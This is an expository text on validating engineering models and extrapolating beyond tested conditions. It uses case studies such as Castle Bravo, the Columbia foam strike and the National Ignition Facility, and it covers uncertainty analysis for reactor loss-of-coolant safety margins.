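Engineers often compare a model with an experiment by plotting both on a graph and seeing whether the lines look close. Roy and Oberkampf prefer a number. The supply temperature in their wind tunnel varies a little from run to run, so both the model and the experiment give a spread of results. For any temperature x, let F(x) be the fraction of simulated results at or below x, and S(x) the same fraction for the measurements. Plotted on a graph, each forms a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The area metric d is the area between the two curves:

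d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

With equal numbers of simulated and measured results, the calculation is simple. Sort each set from lowest to highest, pair them off, and take the average gap. Here is an example with four of each:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (K) | 82 | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Measured (K) | 79 | 83 | 87 | 91 |
| Gap (K) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The average gap, d, is 2 K. The real temperatures vary more than the model predicts, and one is below the 80 K at which air may condense. Comparing only the averages would have shown no error, because both sets average 85 K.

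Roy and Oberkampf apply the metric to ten invented measurements, made by adding a fixed error and some random noise to the model's own results. The measurements range from 78.5 to 86.4 K, and d comes to 2.89 K. Almost all of this is a steady bias, since the measurements average about 2.9 K colder than the model predicts. Because the metric is in kelvins, d can be compared directly with the 5.3 K difference between the original prediction of 85.3 K and the 80 K limit, and it is more than half of that difference.

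The metric works with very few measurements, but the result needs to be interpreted carefully when there are only one or two. In the wind tunnel example, a single measurement at the centre of the model's range would still give a d of about 2.3 K, because one point cannot match a spread of predictions. Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that instrument noise also increases d, since the model predicts variation in air temperature but not thermometer errors.

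A large disagreement between a model and an experiment does not always rule out using the model. Hills and colleagues describe a model that predicts too low a voltage for a component. If even the predicted voltage is high enough for the next component to work, the error is on the safe side and the model may still be useful. In other cases the team may have to improve the model or measure the component's behaviour directly. Unlike people who model the weather, the team can also redesign the component to make its behaviour easier to predict.

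### Why a fitted model can mislead

Adjusting a model until it fits the experiment is the quickest way to remove a disagreement, but it proves little. The National Research Council committee's falling-ball example shows why, in a version that includes air resistance. This version has two unknown parameters: g, which the committee again places only between 8 and 12, and a drag coefficient between 0.2 and 2, which sets how strongly the air slows the ball.

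A model can match an experiment even when its parameters are wrong. For a basketball that weighs 620 grams, measures 24 cm across and falls 20 metres, a model with g set to 9.8 and a drag coefficient of 0.56 predicts a fall of 2.19 seconds. With g set to 12 and a drag coefficient of 1.32, it predicts the same time, because the extra drag offsets gravity that is more than a fifth too strong. Someone who had measured only 20-metre drops could not tell which version was correct.

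A drop from 60 metres would distinguish the two versions. The first predicts 4.4 seconds and the second 5.0, a difference six times the committee's timing error. A model of a reactor can have far more than two adjustable parameters, so there are more ways for one error to offset another.

When a model disagrees with experiments, Roy and Oberkampf prefer to leave the mismatch in place, measure it, and include it in the uncertainty of the prediction. They object to the common habit of tuning the model to fit the tested conditions and then treating it as accurate elsewhere.

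### Predictions made blind

Modellers can tune a model without meaning to. A modeller who knows the measured result may keep looking for mistakes while the prediction is too high and stop looking once it matches. In a blind exercise, the organisers prevent this by withholding the results until everyone has submitted a prediction.

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory ran a blind prediction exercise with a wind turbine in 2000. It tested a two-bladed turbine with a rotor 10 metres across in a NASA wind tunnel, whose test section was about 24 metres high and 37 metres wide. The tunnel provided a steady, well-measured wind, which no outdoor site could. The organisers described the turbine and the test conditions to modellers, who submitted predictions from about 20 computer codes before seeing any measurements. The codes ranged from fairly simple blade calculations to full simulations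 of the airflow.

*NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) compared predictions of a wind turbine's power with measurements. In the easiest conditions, with a light wind blowing straight at the rotor and the air flowing smoothly over the blades, the predictions ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value. In stronger winds, where the flow separates from the blades, they ranged from 30% to 275%. Engineers had been designing and selling wind turbines for decades by then and could correct their models with data from earlier turbines, which the builders of the first machine of its kind cannot do.

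In 2012, Sandia ran a similar exercise on the tearing of metal. Thirteen teams had to predict how a crack would start and spread through a small steel specimen with a notch and several holes. The steel was a common commercial alloy, and the teams received data from standard tests of its strength. The specimen's shape was new, so nobody could look up the answer. Boyce and colleagues (2014) reported in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* that some methods did better than others, but that the predictions varied widely even though the problem looked simple.

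Both exercises tested the modellers' choices as well as the equations. A modeller has to choose a grid, decide which data to trust, and fill gaps in the description of the experiment, and two competent teams may choose differently. A team working alone would not see this source of error, however carefully it checked its calculation. The spread in results is probably not typical of all engineering predictions, because the organisers picked separated airflow and tearing metal, which are both notoriously hard to model. But designers of a new system can rarely choose which physics its safety depends on, so they may face problems that are just as hard.

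### What the standards require

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), contains 43 requirements. It applies only where a NASA programme or office makes it mandatory, and managers can adapt the requirements with formal approval. The standard covers what a team has to do and report, while each technical field chooses its own methods.

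NASA-STD-7009B, the 2024 version of NASA's standard for models and simulations, separates two questions that earlier versions combined. The first is how capable the model is in general, which depends on factors such as data quality, verification and validation. The second is how far people can trust a particular set of results, which also depends on the inputs, the uncertainty, and whether the model suits the problem. A thoroughly tested model can still give worthless results if an analyst uses it for the wrong job. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software company Validas, the ratings run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. For the top validation rating, all the model's outputs must compare favourably with data from the real system across its full range of operation.

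A new spacecraft cannot have a model with that rating before it flies, because there is no real system to supply the data. The flight can still go ahead with a low rating, and the decision-maker can see from the rating how much of the evidence is missing. NASA lets each programme define what it will accept, subject to approval by the agency's technical authority.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards on the same subject, with separate documents for solid structures, for fluid flow and heat transfer, and for relating small-scale nuclear experiments to full-size plants (ASME, 2026). The standard for fluid flow explains how to compare a calculated value with a measured one at a particular point, allowing for errors in both.

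The society wrote VVUQ 40, formerly V&V 40, for medical devices. It calls for stronger evidence for a model the more a decision depends on the model and the more harm a wrong decision would cause. The society's worked example is a tibial tray, the metal plate that sits on top of the shin bone in an artificial knee. The trays come in several sizes. The manufacturer uses the model to find the size most likely to break under repeated loading, then tests that size in a machine.

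The model has limited influence here because a physical test follows. But if the model's ranking were wrong, the weakest tray might go untested, so the manufacturer still needs some evidence that the ranking is right. The manufacturer would need much more evidence to replace the physical test with the model and rely on it to show that no tray would break. Outside medicine, NASA also judges how critical a model is by its influence on a decision and the consequences of that decision.

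Reviewers at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly check that a model is adequate for the type of reactor accident being analyzed. They also check that the applicant has either estimated the uncertainty in the calculation or shown that the results err on the side of caution.

These standards make gaps in the evidence harder to overlook, but they cannot replace the missing experiments. A team that has spent years on a model may rate it too generously, which is one reason NASA also rates technical review.

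### The objection that nobody can validate a model

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) rejected the idea that a model of nature can be validated. One example is a model that predicts how groundwater will move around buried nuclear waste. Such a system is open, in the sense that geologists can sample the rock only in a few places and cannot know everything that will affect it over thousands of years. If a prediction fails, they may not be able to tell whether the error is in the theory or in one of the many assumptions they used to fill the gaps.

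A successful prediction does not prove that a model is true either. Two errors may have cancelled, or a different model might have predicted the same result, as the two versions of the basketball calculation did for the 20-metre drop. Concluding that the model is true is the same logical fallacy as concluding from a wet street that it has rained, when a water main may have burst. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that successful predictions can support a model to some degree, but they objected to calling it "verified" or "validated" because the public is likely to think these words mean the model is true.

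Engineers can accept the logic and still defend the practice, because they claim only that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. An operator who must know the temperature in a wind tunnel to within 3 K needs good evidence that the model's error is smaller than that in the conditions that matter, but does not need a true theory of air.

Engineers also have an advantage over geologists because they can make their systems less open. They choose the steel, measure the air supply, and repeat a test with one thing changed. By testing components separately, they can often catch errors that would cancel each other out in a test of the whole machine. They can't catch every error this way, and Oreskes and colleagues were right that "validated" can suggest more certainty than anyone has.

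The engineers' defence also depends on having measured the model's error under conditions close to the intended use. Nobody has measured that error for conditions beyond the experiments. Roy and Oberkampf accept that modellers making predictions for such conditions cannot assess the model's accuracy, and can only estimate how uncertain it might be.

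## Predicting beyond the tested conditions

Builders of a new system can seldom avoid extrapolating. When structural engineers design a tower in a new shape, they calculate how far it will lean in a gale before anyone has put a load on it, and people trust the result enough to live in the tower. The calculation combines the balance of forces, which nobody doubts, with a rule for how far steel stretches under load, which laboratories have tested on many samples. The rule still applies to the new tower because its steel will stretch no further than the samples did.

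### A reliable theory with a weaker model inside it

Oliver and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method. They write the reliable theory as

R(u, τ; r) = 0

For the tower, R is the balance of forces. The letter r describes the scenario, such as the tower's shape and the wind, and u is the solution, meaning how far each part moves. The theory also needs τ, the stress in the steel, but does not supply it. The engineers have to get τ from an embedded model:

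τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ)

θ stands for parameters fitted to data, such as the stiffness of the steel, and s stands for the embedded model's own scenario, which may be just the temperature. Because s and r differ, the engineers can predict how the whole system will behave far outside anything tested while the embedded model stays within its tested range. Oliver and colleagues require the embedded model to stay within that range, so that only the reliable theory extrapolates.

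A curve fitted to past results does not justify predictions beyond the tested conditions, because no reliable theory supports it. Butler and Finelli extended such a curve, of falling failure rates, to flight-control software.

The method also changes where engineers account for a model's error. A common approach is to correct the output. If the model puts the tower's lean 2 cm too low in every test, the analyst adds 2 cm. But that correction gives no help with the stress at a joint, which nobody has measured. Oliver and colleagues instead add an uncertain term to the embedded model, where the error arises:

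τ ≈ τₘ + ε

The uncertainty then passes through the equations to every output. Engineers can learn about ε from measurements of the lean, and so estimate how uncertain the stress is.

The work has three steps. In the first, calibration, the engineers fit θ and ε to data and record how uncertain the fitted values are. In the second, validation, they check whether each measurement is plausible under the model, given all its uncertainties. They score this with γ, which is roughly the model's probability of a result at least as unlikely as the one observed. If γ falls below a limit such as 0.05 or 0.01, they reject the model.

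If the model passes, the engineers move to the last step, predictive assessment. They ask whether the quantity of interest depends on anything the data did not test, and whether any embedded model will be used outside its tested range. They have to answer these questions from their knowledge of how the system works, not with a statistical formula.

### A mass on a spring

Oliver and colleagues demonstrate the method on a mass attached to a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion like a car's shock absorber. The reliable theory is Newton's second law. The embedded models are a spring force proportional to the distance x from the rest position, and a damping force proportional to speed. Together they give

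m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0

where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and c the strength of the damper. The engineers pull the mass 4 units to one side and let go. They have records of its position at eight later moments, for a mass of 1 and a mass of 2, with measurement errors of about 0.01. They want to know the top speed of a mass of 5, so both the mass and the quantity are new.

The data come from a simulation in which the damper's fluid warms up as it works, which weakens the damping. The engineers, unaware of this, assume the equation is right and fit it to the data for the mass of 1, which gives k ≈ 2.95 (the true value is 3) and c ≈ 0.8. The gaps between the fit and the data are small compared with the 4-unit swing, and the fit would look good on a graph. But at three of the eight moments γ is about one in a million or less. Measurement error cannot explain the gaps, so Oliver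 and colleagues reject the model.

With its fitted values, the rejected model would have predicted a top speed of about 2.64 for the mass of 5, close to the true equations' value of about 2.61. But the engineers could not have known this, because they had evidence that something was missing from the model and no way to tell whether its effect would grow or shrink with a heavier mass.

Suppose they suspect the damper but do not know what is wrong with it. If they let c vary over a range wide enough to cover the data, the model passes. Oliver and colleagues still refuse to extrapolate, because without an explanation for the variation nobody can say how large it will be for a mass of 5.

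Now suppose someone notices that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses its energy more slowly, so the damper should warm less and c should vary less. If so, a range of c learned from a light mass will be too wide for a heavy one, which is safer than too narrow. The engineers can test this by fitting the mass of 2 separately. The standard deviation of c falls by 44%, from 0.041 to 0.023, as the explanation implies. They then predict the top speed for the mass of 5, and the true value is reasonably likely under the model.

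After someone touched the damper, the engineers had a physical explanation they could test, although the equations and statistics had not changed. The test was modest because it compared masses of 1 and 2 to support a prediction for 5.

A model can also fit every measurement and still get the quantity of interest wrong. Suppose the engineers had recorded only where the mass came to rest. It stops at zero however strong the damper is, so any value of c would fit. But with k = 3, the top speed of the mass of 5 is about 2.7 if c is 0.8 and about 2.3 if c is 1.6.

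Oliver and colleagues describe a version that is harder to spot, in which an embedded model omits something that matters, such as temperature. Simple bench tests may not reveal the omission because the modeled part stays cool. Tests of the whole machine may not reveal it either, if they measure something the part hardly affects. To catch it, engineers need a test that is close to real conditions and measures something the part strongly affects. Oliver and colleagues accept that their method may not detect a phenomenon that nobody has thought of, so engineers have to allow for unknown flaws separately.

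### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new type of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, called Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. Accounts of the predicted yield differ. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7 megatons. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives a best guess of 6 megatons and a range of 4 to 8. *Castle Bravo* (2013), a US government history, says the designers had calculated an upper limit of at least 15 megatons, though they did not expect the bomb to reach it.

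Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual explanation false. According to that explanation, the designers treated lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, as inert, but it reacted and doubled the yield. Physicists did know little about the reaction at the time, and the estimate of how readily it occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos ran the problem on modern codes, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield, and Livermore, the other main US weapons laboratory, got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the calculations, perhaps in the way materials under extreme conditions were represented, and think the true cause may never be fully understood.

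A large error in one component of a calculation matters only if the quantity of interest is sensitive to it. The lithium explanation seemed convincing because one component was badly wrong. Investigators who find such an error after a failure still have to check that it could have caused the failure.

The test's planners also mispredicted where the fallout would land, and the reasons for that failure are much clearer. Their main evidence came from Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952. Monitors could account for only about 5% of its radioactive debris, and the rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere. Not all the planners relied on this evidence, but they calculated that particles falling at the usual 5,000 feet an hour from 60,000 feet, where the stratosphere begins, would take 12 hours to land. By then the debris would have dispersed and lost much of its radioactivity. They therefore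 based the forecast on a column of debris 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere.

They also added safety factors. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included particles as small as 70 micrometres instead of 100, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

According to the forecast, the inhabited atolls would be safe. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, and the test overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. The cloud had spread to about 100 miles across at the top and carried bits of coral up to a millimetre wide, which fell far faster than the planners had assumed.

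The safety factors adjusted the angle and the particle size, so they could not make up for leaving out the top of the cloud. *Castle Bravo* argues that the fallout would have reached the atolls even at the predicted yield, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud almost as high. Before the Bravo test, naval scientists had also scaled up the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada to the size of the planned bombs, and wrongly predicted that the inhabited atolls would be well clear of danger.

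### The first Space Shuttle flight, 1981

NASA had flown its earlier crewed spacecraft without people first. The Space Shuttle needed pilots, so astronauts John Young and Robert Crippen were aboard on its first orbital flight in April 1981. NASA had tested gliding and landing by releasing a prototype from the top of a Boeing 747, but it relied on wind tunnels and calculations for the fastest part of re-entry.

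The Shuttle kept its nose at the right angle partly with the body flap, a hinged panel below the engines. Engineers expected the flap to settle at around 8 degrees during the hypersonic part of re-entry, above five times the speed of sound. It went to about 16 degrees, and its limit was 22.5.

Air in front of a returning spacecraft gets so hot that its molecules break apart, which changes the pressure along the underside. Wind tunnels could reproduce the Shuttle's speed relative to the speed of sound, but their air was too cool for its molecules to break apart. In later calculations, this difference accounted for most of the error. The prediction's model of air did not apply at those temperatures, although the laws of gas flow still did. The crew landed safely because the designers had given the flap much more travel than the prediction called for.

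On the same flight, the pressure wave from the booster rockets at lift-off was much stronger than engineers had predicted from scale-model tests, which used a motor that ignited more gently. Before the second flight, NASA added water to absorb the wave.

### Columbia's foam strike, 2003

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the Shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an equation for how deeply debris penetrates the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the equation:

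p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

The depth p depends on the debris's length L, diameter d, density ρ and speed V, on the speed V\* needed to break the tile's coating, and on the tile's strength S and density ρₜ. Engineers had adapted it from a 1966 equation for tiny meteoroids, and 0.0195 is simply a number that fits the data. Crater was therefore almost entirely an empirical fit. It had no reliable theory to carry it beyond its tests, and Columbia's foam was far beyond them in size:

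| | Range for Crater | Boeing's estimate for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The board's best estimate was that the foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test debris. Boeing's other estimate of its dimensions would make it 640 times as large. Nobody had tested anything bigger because nobody believed debris that large could hit the Shuttle.

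Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. Crater left out the dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile, and this reason deserved some weight because it was based on the physics of the tile. Crater had also overestimated the damage in tests with small debris. The engineers assumed it would do the same at 400 times the tested volume, but they had no evidence for that.

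The foam had actually hit the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material, reinforced carbon. The engineers had a similar equation for this material, based on 1984 tests with small pieces of ice, which predicted that debris would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees. Only one of the 15 paths they calculated for the foam ended at the leading edge, at an angle of 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not break through. Some of them were uncomfortable with this judgment, but they did not analyze the leading edge further and never fully explained the judgment's uncertainties to the managers.

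Hot gas entered the wing through a hole in the leading edge during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that in June 2003 investigators damaged a replica of the leading edge by firing a 1.6-pound block of foam at it at 768 feet per second. After further testing in July, the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said he had "a very high degree of confidence" that the foam had caused the accident, according to Spaceflight Now. Nobody ran the decisive test until after the accident, although it was possible on the ground.

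### The National Ignition Facility, 2009 to 2022

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a capsule of hydrogen fuel about 2 millimetres across. The capsule implodes, and the nuclei inside fuse. Scientists there count a shot as ignition if the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered to the target.

When the facility opened in 2009, its lasers could deliver more than 50 times as much energy as any before them. Computer codes that physicists had tested on smaller lasers indicated that it would achieve ignition, and its scientists aimed to do so by the autumn of 2012. They fell far short, with fusion yields typically 3 to 10 times lower than the codes predicted. The capsules imploded unevenly, and small flaws in them grew and mixed cold material into the hot fuel.

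Ignition is especially hard to predict because fusion heats the fuel, and hotter fuel fuses faster. Near the threshold, a slight difference in the capsule or the laser pulse can change the yield severalfold. In August 2021 one shot released about 1.3 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. When the scientists tried to repeat it, their best attempt released about half as much.

Before the shot of 5 December 2022, scientists at the facility forecast the result using a machine-learning model trained on simulations and on measurements from earlier shots. The measurements showed how much supposedly identical shots differed, so the model could give probabilities instead of a single yield. It put the chance of ignition at just over 70%. The shot achieved ignition, with fusion releasing 3.15 megajoules after the lasers delivered 2.05.

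The new model had a much easier task than the codes of 2009. The laser energy was less than 10% higher than in the August 2021 shot, and the model's training data included shots close to the threshold. One success is also weak evidence about whether 70% was the right figure, since it would have been consistent with a forecast of 55% or 95% too.

### Signs of a bad extrapolation

The easiest sign to check is an embedded model used outside its tested range. Engineers can run the whole model and compare the conditions each component meets with those in its tests. For Crater, comparing sizes would have been enough. But engineers have to compare the right variables. The Shuttle's wind-tunnel data looked adequate when judged by speed relative to sound, but fell far short on air temperature. Oliver and colleagues note that for many models nobody has yet worked out which variables define the range.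 Engineers may also disagree about whether the tests came close enough to operating conditions, as they did over the heat shield of the Artemis II spacecraft.

A new phenomenon is harder to anticipate, but it often appears where processes that engineers have tested separately begin to affect each other. *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering* (Oberkampf, 2007) reported that models at Sandia were commonly inaccurate when nobody had tested the processes in combination. Oberkampf suggested estimating the uncertainty by comparing different ways of modelling the physics. If two reasonable models agree in the tested range and diverge outside it, the engineers at least know that they cannot use the data to choose between them.

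The natural precaution of allowing more uncertainty the further a prediction reaches does not work when behavior changes abruptly at a threshold. *Real-Space Model Validation and Predictor-Corrector Extrapolation* (Romero, 2018) applies a careful version of this precaution to loaded beams. An analyst fits the stiffness of the metal at 20 °C, measures the model's error on two beams at 60 °C, and then predicts how beams will bend at a higher temperature. The analyst runs the model with and without a correction for the measured error, and widens the uncertainty according to how far the predicted bending has moved from the tested case. This works if the error grows smoothly. But the distance comes from the model's own prediction, so if the metal softens abruptly at some temperature and the model leaves that out, the uncertainty will hardly widen.

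The last sign is a quantity that nobody has measured. The planners of Castle Bravo knew that 95% of the debris from the Mike test had not been found, and they assumed that it had not fallen nearby. After Bravo, scientists quickly arranged to collect water samples from the open sea east of Bikini, and that May they used the samples to map the fallout from a 13.5-megaton test. A similar survey after Mike, sixteen months before Bravo, might have shown the planners where the debris went.

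## Turning a prediction into a safety margin

Suppose a tested model predicts that the fuel cladding in a reactor will reach 1,850 °F in a certain accident. The legal limit is 2,200 °F, so the margin is 350 °F. Whether that is enough depends on how wrong the prediction could be, which can't be determined from the predicted temperature alone.

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor and water escapes from the core. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel, known as cladding, get hotter until emergency pumps refill the core. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam and becomes brittle, so the tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them.

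The American rule on this accident is 10 CFR 50.46. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the calculated peak temperature of the cladding to 2,200 °F, about 1,200 °C. The reaction with steam may consume no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The rule was still in force in July 2026. It limits calculated temperatures because measuring the real ones would require cutting the largest pipe of a working power plant.

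### Chance and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty comes from real variation in the world. For example, the water in the emergency tanks is warmer in some accidents than in others, and more study won't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Steam carries heat away from the cladding at a definite rate, but engineers may know only that the rate lies between two values. Better experiments would narrow that range.

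The same quantity can be uncertain because of chance or because of missing knowledge, depending on the question. Roy and Oberkampf give the example of a factory that makes parts about half a metre long. The length of the next part is a matter of chance, while a part already made has a fixed length that nobody has measured yet. If the factory has measured only three parts, its engineers also don't know how much the lengths vary, so both kinds of uncertainty are present.

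In an imaginary reactor, four things vary independently and by chance from one accident to the next: the power level when the pipe breaks, the distribution of heat in the core, the temperature of the emergency water, and the time the pumps take to start. Each alone would give the peak temperature a standard deviation of 50 °F. Together they give it a standard deviation of 100 °F, because the standard deviations of independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The engineers are also unsure how well steam cools the cladding. The average peak is 1,700 °F if the steam cools it as well as it possibly could, and 2,000 °F if it cools it as badly as it could.

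Roy and Oberkampf keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart with a nested calculation:

1. Choose one possible value for each thing the engineers don't know, in this case the rate of cooling by steam.
2. Hold that value fixed and run the model many times, drawing the four chance quantities at random for each run. Plot the fraction of runs that stay below each temperature. The result is one probability curve.
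3. Go back, choose another possible rate of cooling, and produce another curve. Repeat until the choices cover the whole range.

If the temperatures follow a normal distribution, three of the curves look like this:

| Cooling by steam | Average peak | 95% of accidents stay below | Chance of staying below 2,200 °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,700 °F | 1,864 °F | Over 99.9999% |
| Middling | 1,850 °F | 2,014 °F | 99.98% |
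| Weak | 2,000 °F | 2,164 °F | 97.7% |

The band that contains all the curves is a probability box, or p-box. The slope of each curve shows the effect of chance, and the width of the band shows the effect of missing knowledge. For this reactor, the chance of staying below the limit is between 97.7% and almost 100%, and the engineers have no grounds for a more exact figure. Anyone making a safety decision should use the least favourable edge of the band, which here is 97.7%. The reactor therefore meets a requirement of a 95% chance of staying below 2,200 °F, but not a requirement of 99%.

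Many statisticians would instead take a Bayesian approach to the rate of cooling, in which the engineers assign each possible rate a probability according to how strongly they believe in it. If they consider every rate in the range equally likely, the overall chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.3%, and the reactor also meets the 99% requirement. A fair objection to the p-box is that it gives an extreme rate as much weight as one that most experts favour. But nobody measured those equal probabilities, and if steam cools the cladding poorly, it will do so in every accident, and the chance of exceeding the limit will be 2.3%, about eight times the Bayesian figure. Where failure is unacceptable, the p-box is the safer basis for a decision unless experiments support the probabilities.

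The band so far assumes that only the model's inputs could be wrong. Roy and Oberkampf widen it to allow for numerical error and for the model's measured disagreement with experiments. They fit a trend to that disagreement across the tested conditions, extrapolate it to the accident conditions, and add an allowance for the uncertainty of the extrapolation. Suppose the trend gives 30 °F and the allowance is 70 °F. The least favourable curve then moves up by 100 °F, the chance of staying below the limit falls to 84%, and the reactor fails even the 95% requirement.

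Imprecise experiments should widen the band too. Romero argues in *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions* that analysts must carry the experimental uncertainty into any prediction they make with the model.

### Pessimistic assumptions or a realistic estimate

The rule lets a plant's owner calculate the peak temperature in either of two ways. The older, conservative method follows Appendix K of the regulations, which requires pessimistic assumptions, such as that radioactive decay produces 20% more heat than the value in a 1971 standard. Since 1988 owners have also been able to use a realistic model, an approach called best estimate plus uncertainty. They must compare the model with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor stays within the limits. The rule does not define "high" numerically,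 but NRC guidance accepts 95%.

The choice can decide whether a reactor passes. In the imaginary reactor, a conservative analyst might set each of the four chance quantities at a level that only one accident in twenty would exceed. Each adds about 82 °F, or 329 °F in all. The analyst also assumes the weakest cooling, which adds another 150 °F. These additions raise the central estimate from 1,850 °F to 2,329 °F, so the reactor fails because it is 129 °F over the limit.

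All four quantities would be that bad together in only one accident in 160,000. Accidents can also get that hot in other ways, but even with the weakest cooling, only about one in 2,000 would exceed 2,329 °F. The p-box analysis still assumes the weakest cooling but lets the other four quantities vary as they really would. It gives 2,164 °F, so the reactor passes before any allowance for model error.

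The conservative method requires only a defensible worst value for each input, which is easier to find than a probability distribution, and a reviewer can check the assumptions one by one. The excess pessimism may also cover an unknown error, but no one can tell how much protection it provides or whether it covers the errors actually present in the prediction.

Whether an assumption is pessimistic also depends on the quantity being predicted. Assuming low pressure in the containment building is pessimistic for the fuel, because low pressure slows the refilling of the core and makes the cladding hotter. For the strength of the building, the pessimistic assumption is high pressure. Combining assumptions that are pessimistic for one quantity may therefore give a misleading answer for another.

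A realistic analysis shows which uncertainties matter most, so the owner knows which experiments would be worth paying for. It also needs much more evidence. If the analysts make the input ranges too narrow, the calculated margin grows, and there is no deliberate pessimism to compensate for the error. The realistic method is probably the better guide for a familiar type of reactor with plenty of test data, but a pessimistic bound may be the only defensible option for a new type with little data.

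### Why 59 runs are enough

One run of a reactor code can take hours, and a nested calculation may need many thousands of runs. Analysts therefore often use a shortcut based on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They run the code 59 times, drawing all the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the highest temperature.

Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T. But any one random run has a 95% chance of falling below it, so the chance that all 59 runs fall below it is

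0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

The chance that at least one run reaches T or higher is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951

If at least one run reaches T, the highest of the 59 temperatures is at least T. The analysts can say with 95% confidence that this highest temperature is an upper bound for at least 95% of possible outcomes. With 58 runs, the confidence would be just under 95%. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean safety record, with "stays below T" in place of "does not fail".

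The number of runs needed does not depend on the shape of the temperature distribution or on the number of uncertain inputs, which makes the method very attractive for codes with dozens of them. A joint guarantee for three outputs, such as temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, requires 124 runs.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The analysts draw each set of inputs independently, from distributions that describe the real uncertainty. If the distributions are too narrow, so is the result.
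- The code is right, or the analysts have included its errors among the uncertain inputs. The 59 runs bound what the code would calculate, which may differ from what the reactor would do.
- The analysts fix the number of runs in advance and keep every result. Suppose 5% of a reactor's possible outcomes exceed the limit. One set of 59 runs has about a 5% chance of missing them all. An analyst who runs ten sets and reports the best has a 39% chance of getting a clean one.

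The highest of 59 runs also varies considerably from one set of runs to the next. If the imaginary reactor's rate of cooling is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, T is 2,067 °F, but the highest run will typically be around 2,140 °F. In about 15% of sets, at least one run will exceed 2,200 °F, although 99.7% of possible outcomes are below that temperature. Analysts can get a steadier bound by making 93 runs and taking the second highest.

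Drawing everything at random also treats ignorance of a fixed quantity as if it were chance. If steam cools the cladding badly, 95% of accidents stay below 2,164 °F, not 2,067 °F. An analyst can avoid this problem and still use 59 runs by fixing the rate of cooling at its worst value and drawing only the chance quantities at random.

### The 2026 proposal

The NRC proposed in July 2026 to let nuclear plant owners use less pessimistic analysis for the largest pipe breaks. Under this option, owners would treat breaks above a certain size as too rare to be part of the plant's design basis, the set of accidents that the safety systems must handle under strict assumptions. They could analyse these breaks under expected operating conditions, without adding biases or uncertainties, and would not have to assume that outside power or another piece of equipment fails at the same time. They would still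 have to show that the plant can cope with a complete break of its largest pipe, and the requirements for smaller breaks would stay the same.

For the imaginary reactor, an analysis without uncertainties would give 1,850 °F, with nothing added for uncertainty. Safety would then depend less on the margin and more on the break being rare. That is reasonable if the break is rare enough, but the estimate of its rarity is also a prediction. When the NRC first worked out the dividing size for an earlier version of the rule, it had too little data to calculate which breaks would happen about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, so it asked experts. It then raised the size to allow for uncertainty and for causes of pipe breaks that the experts had not considered.

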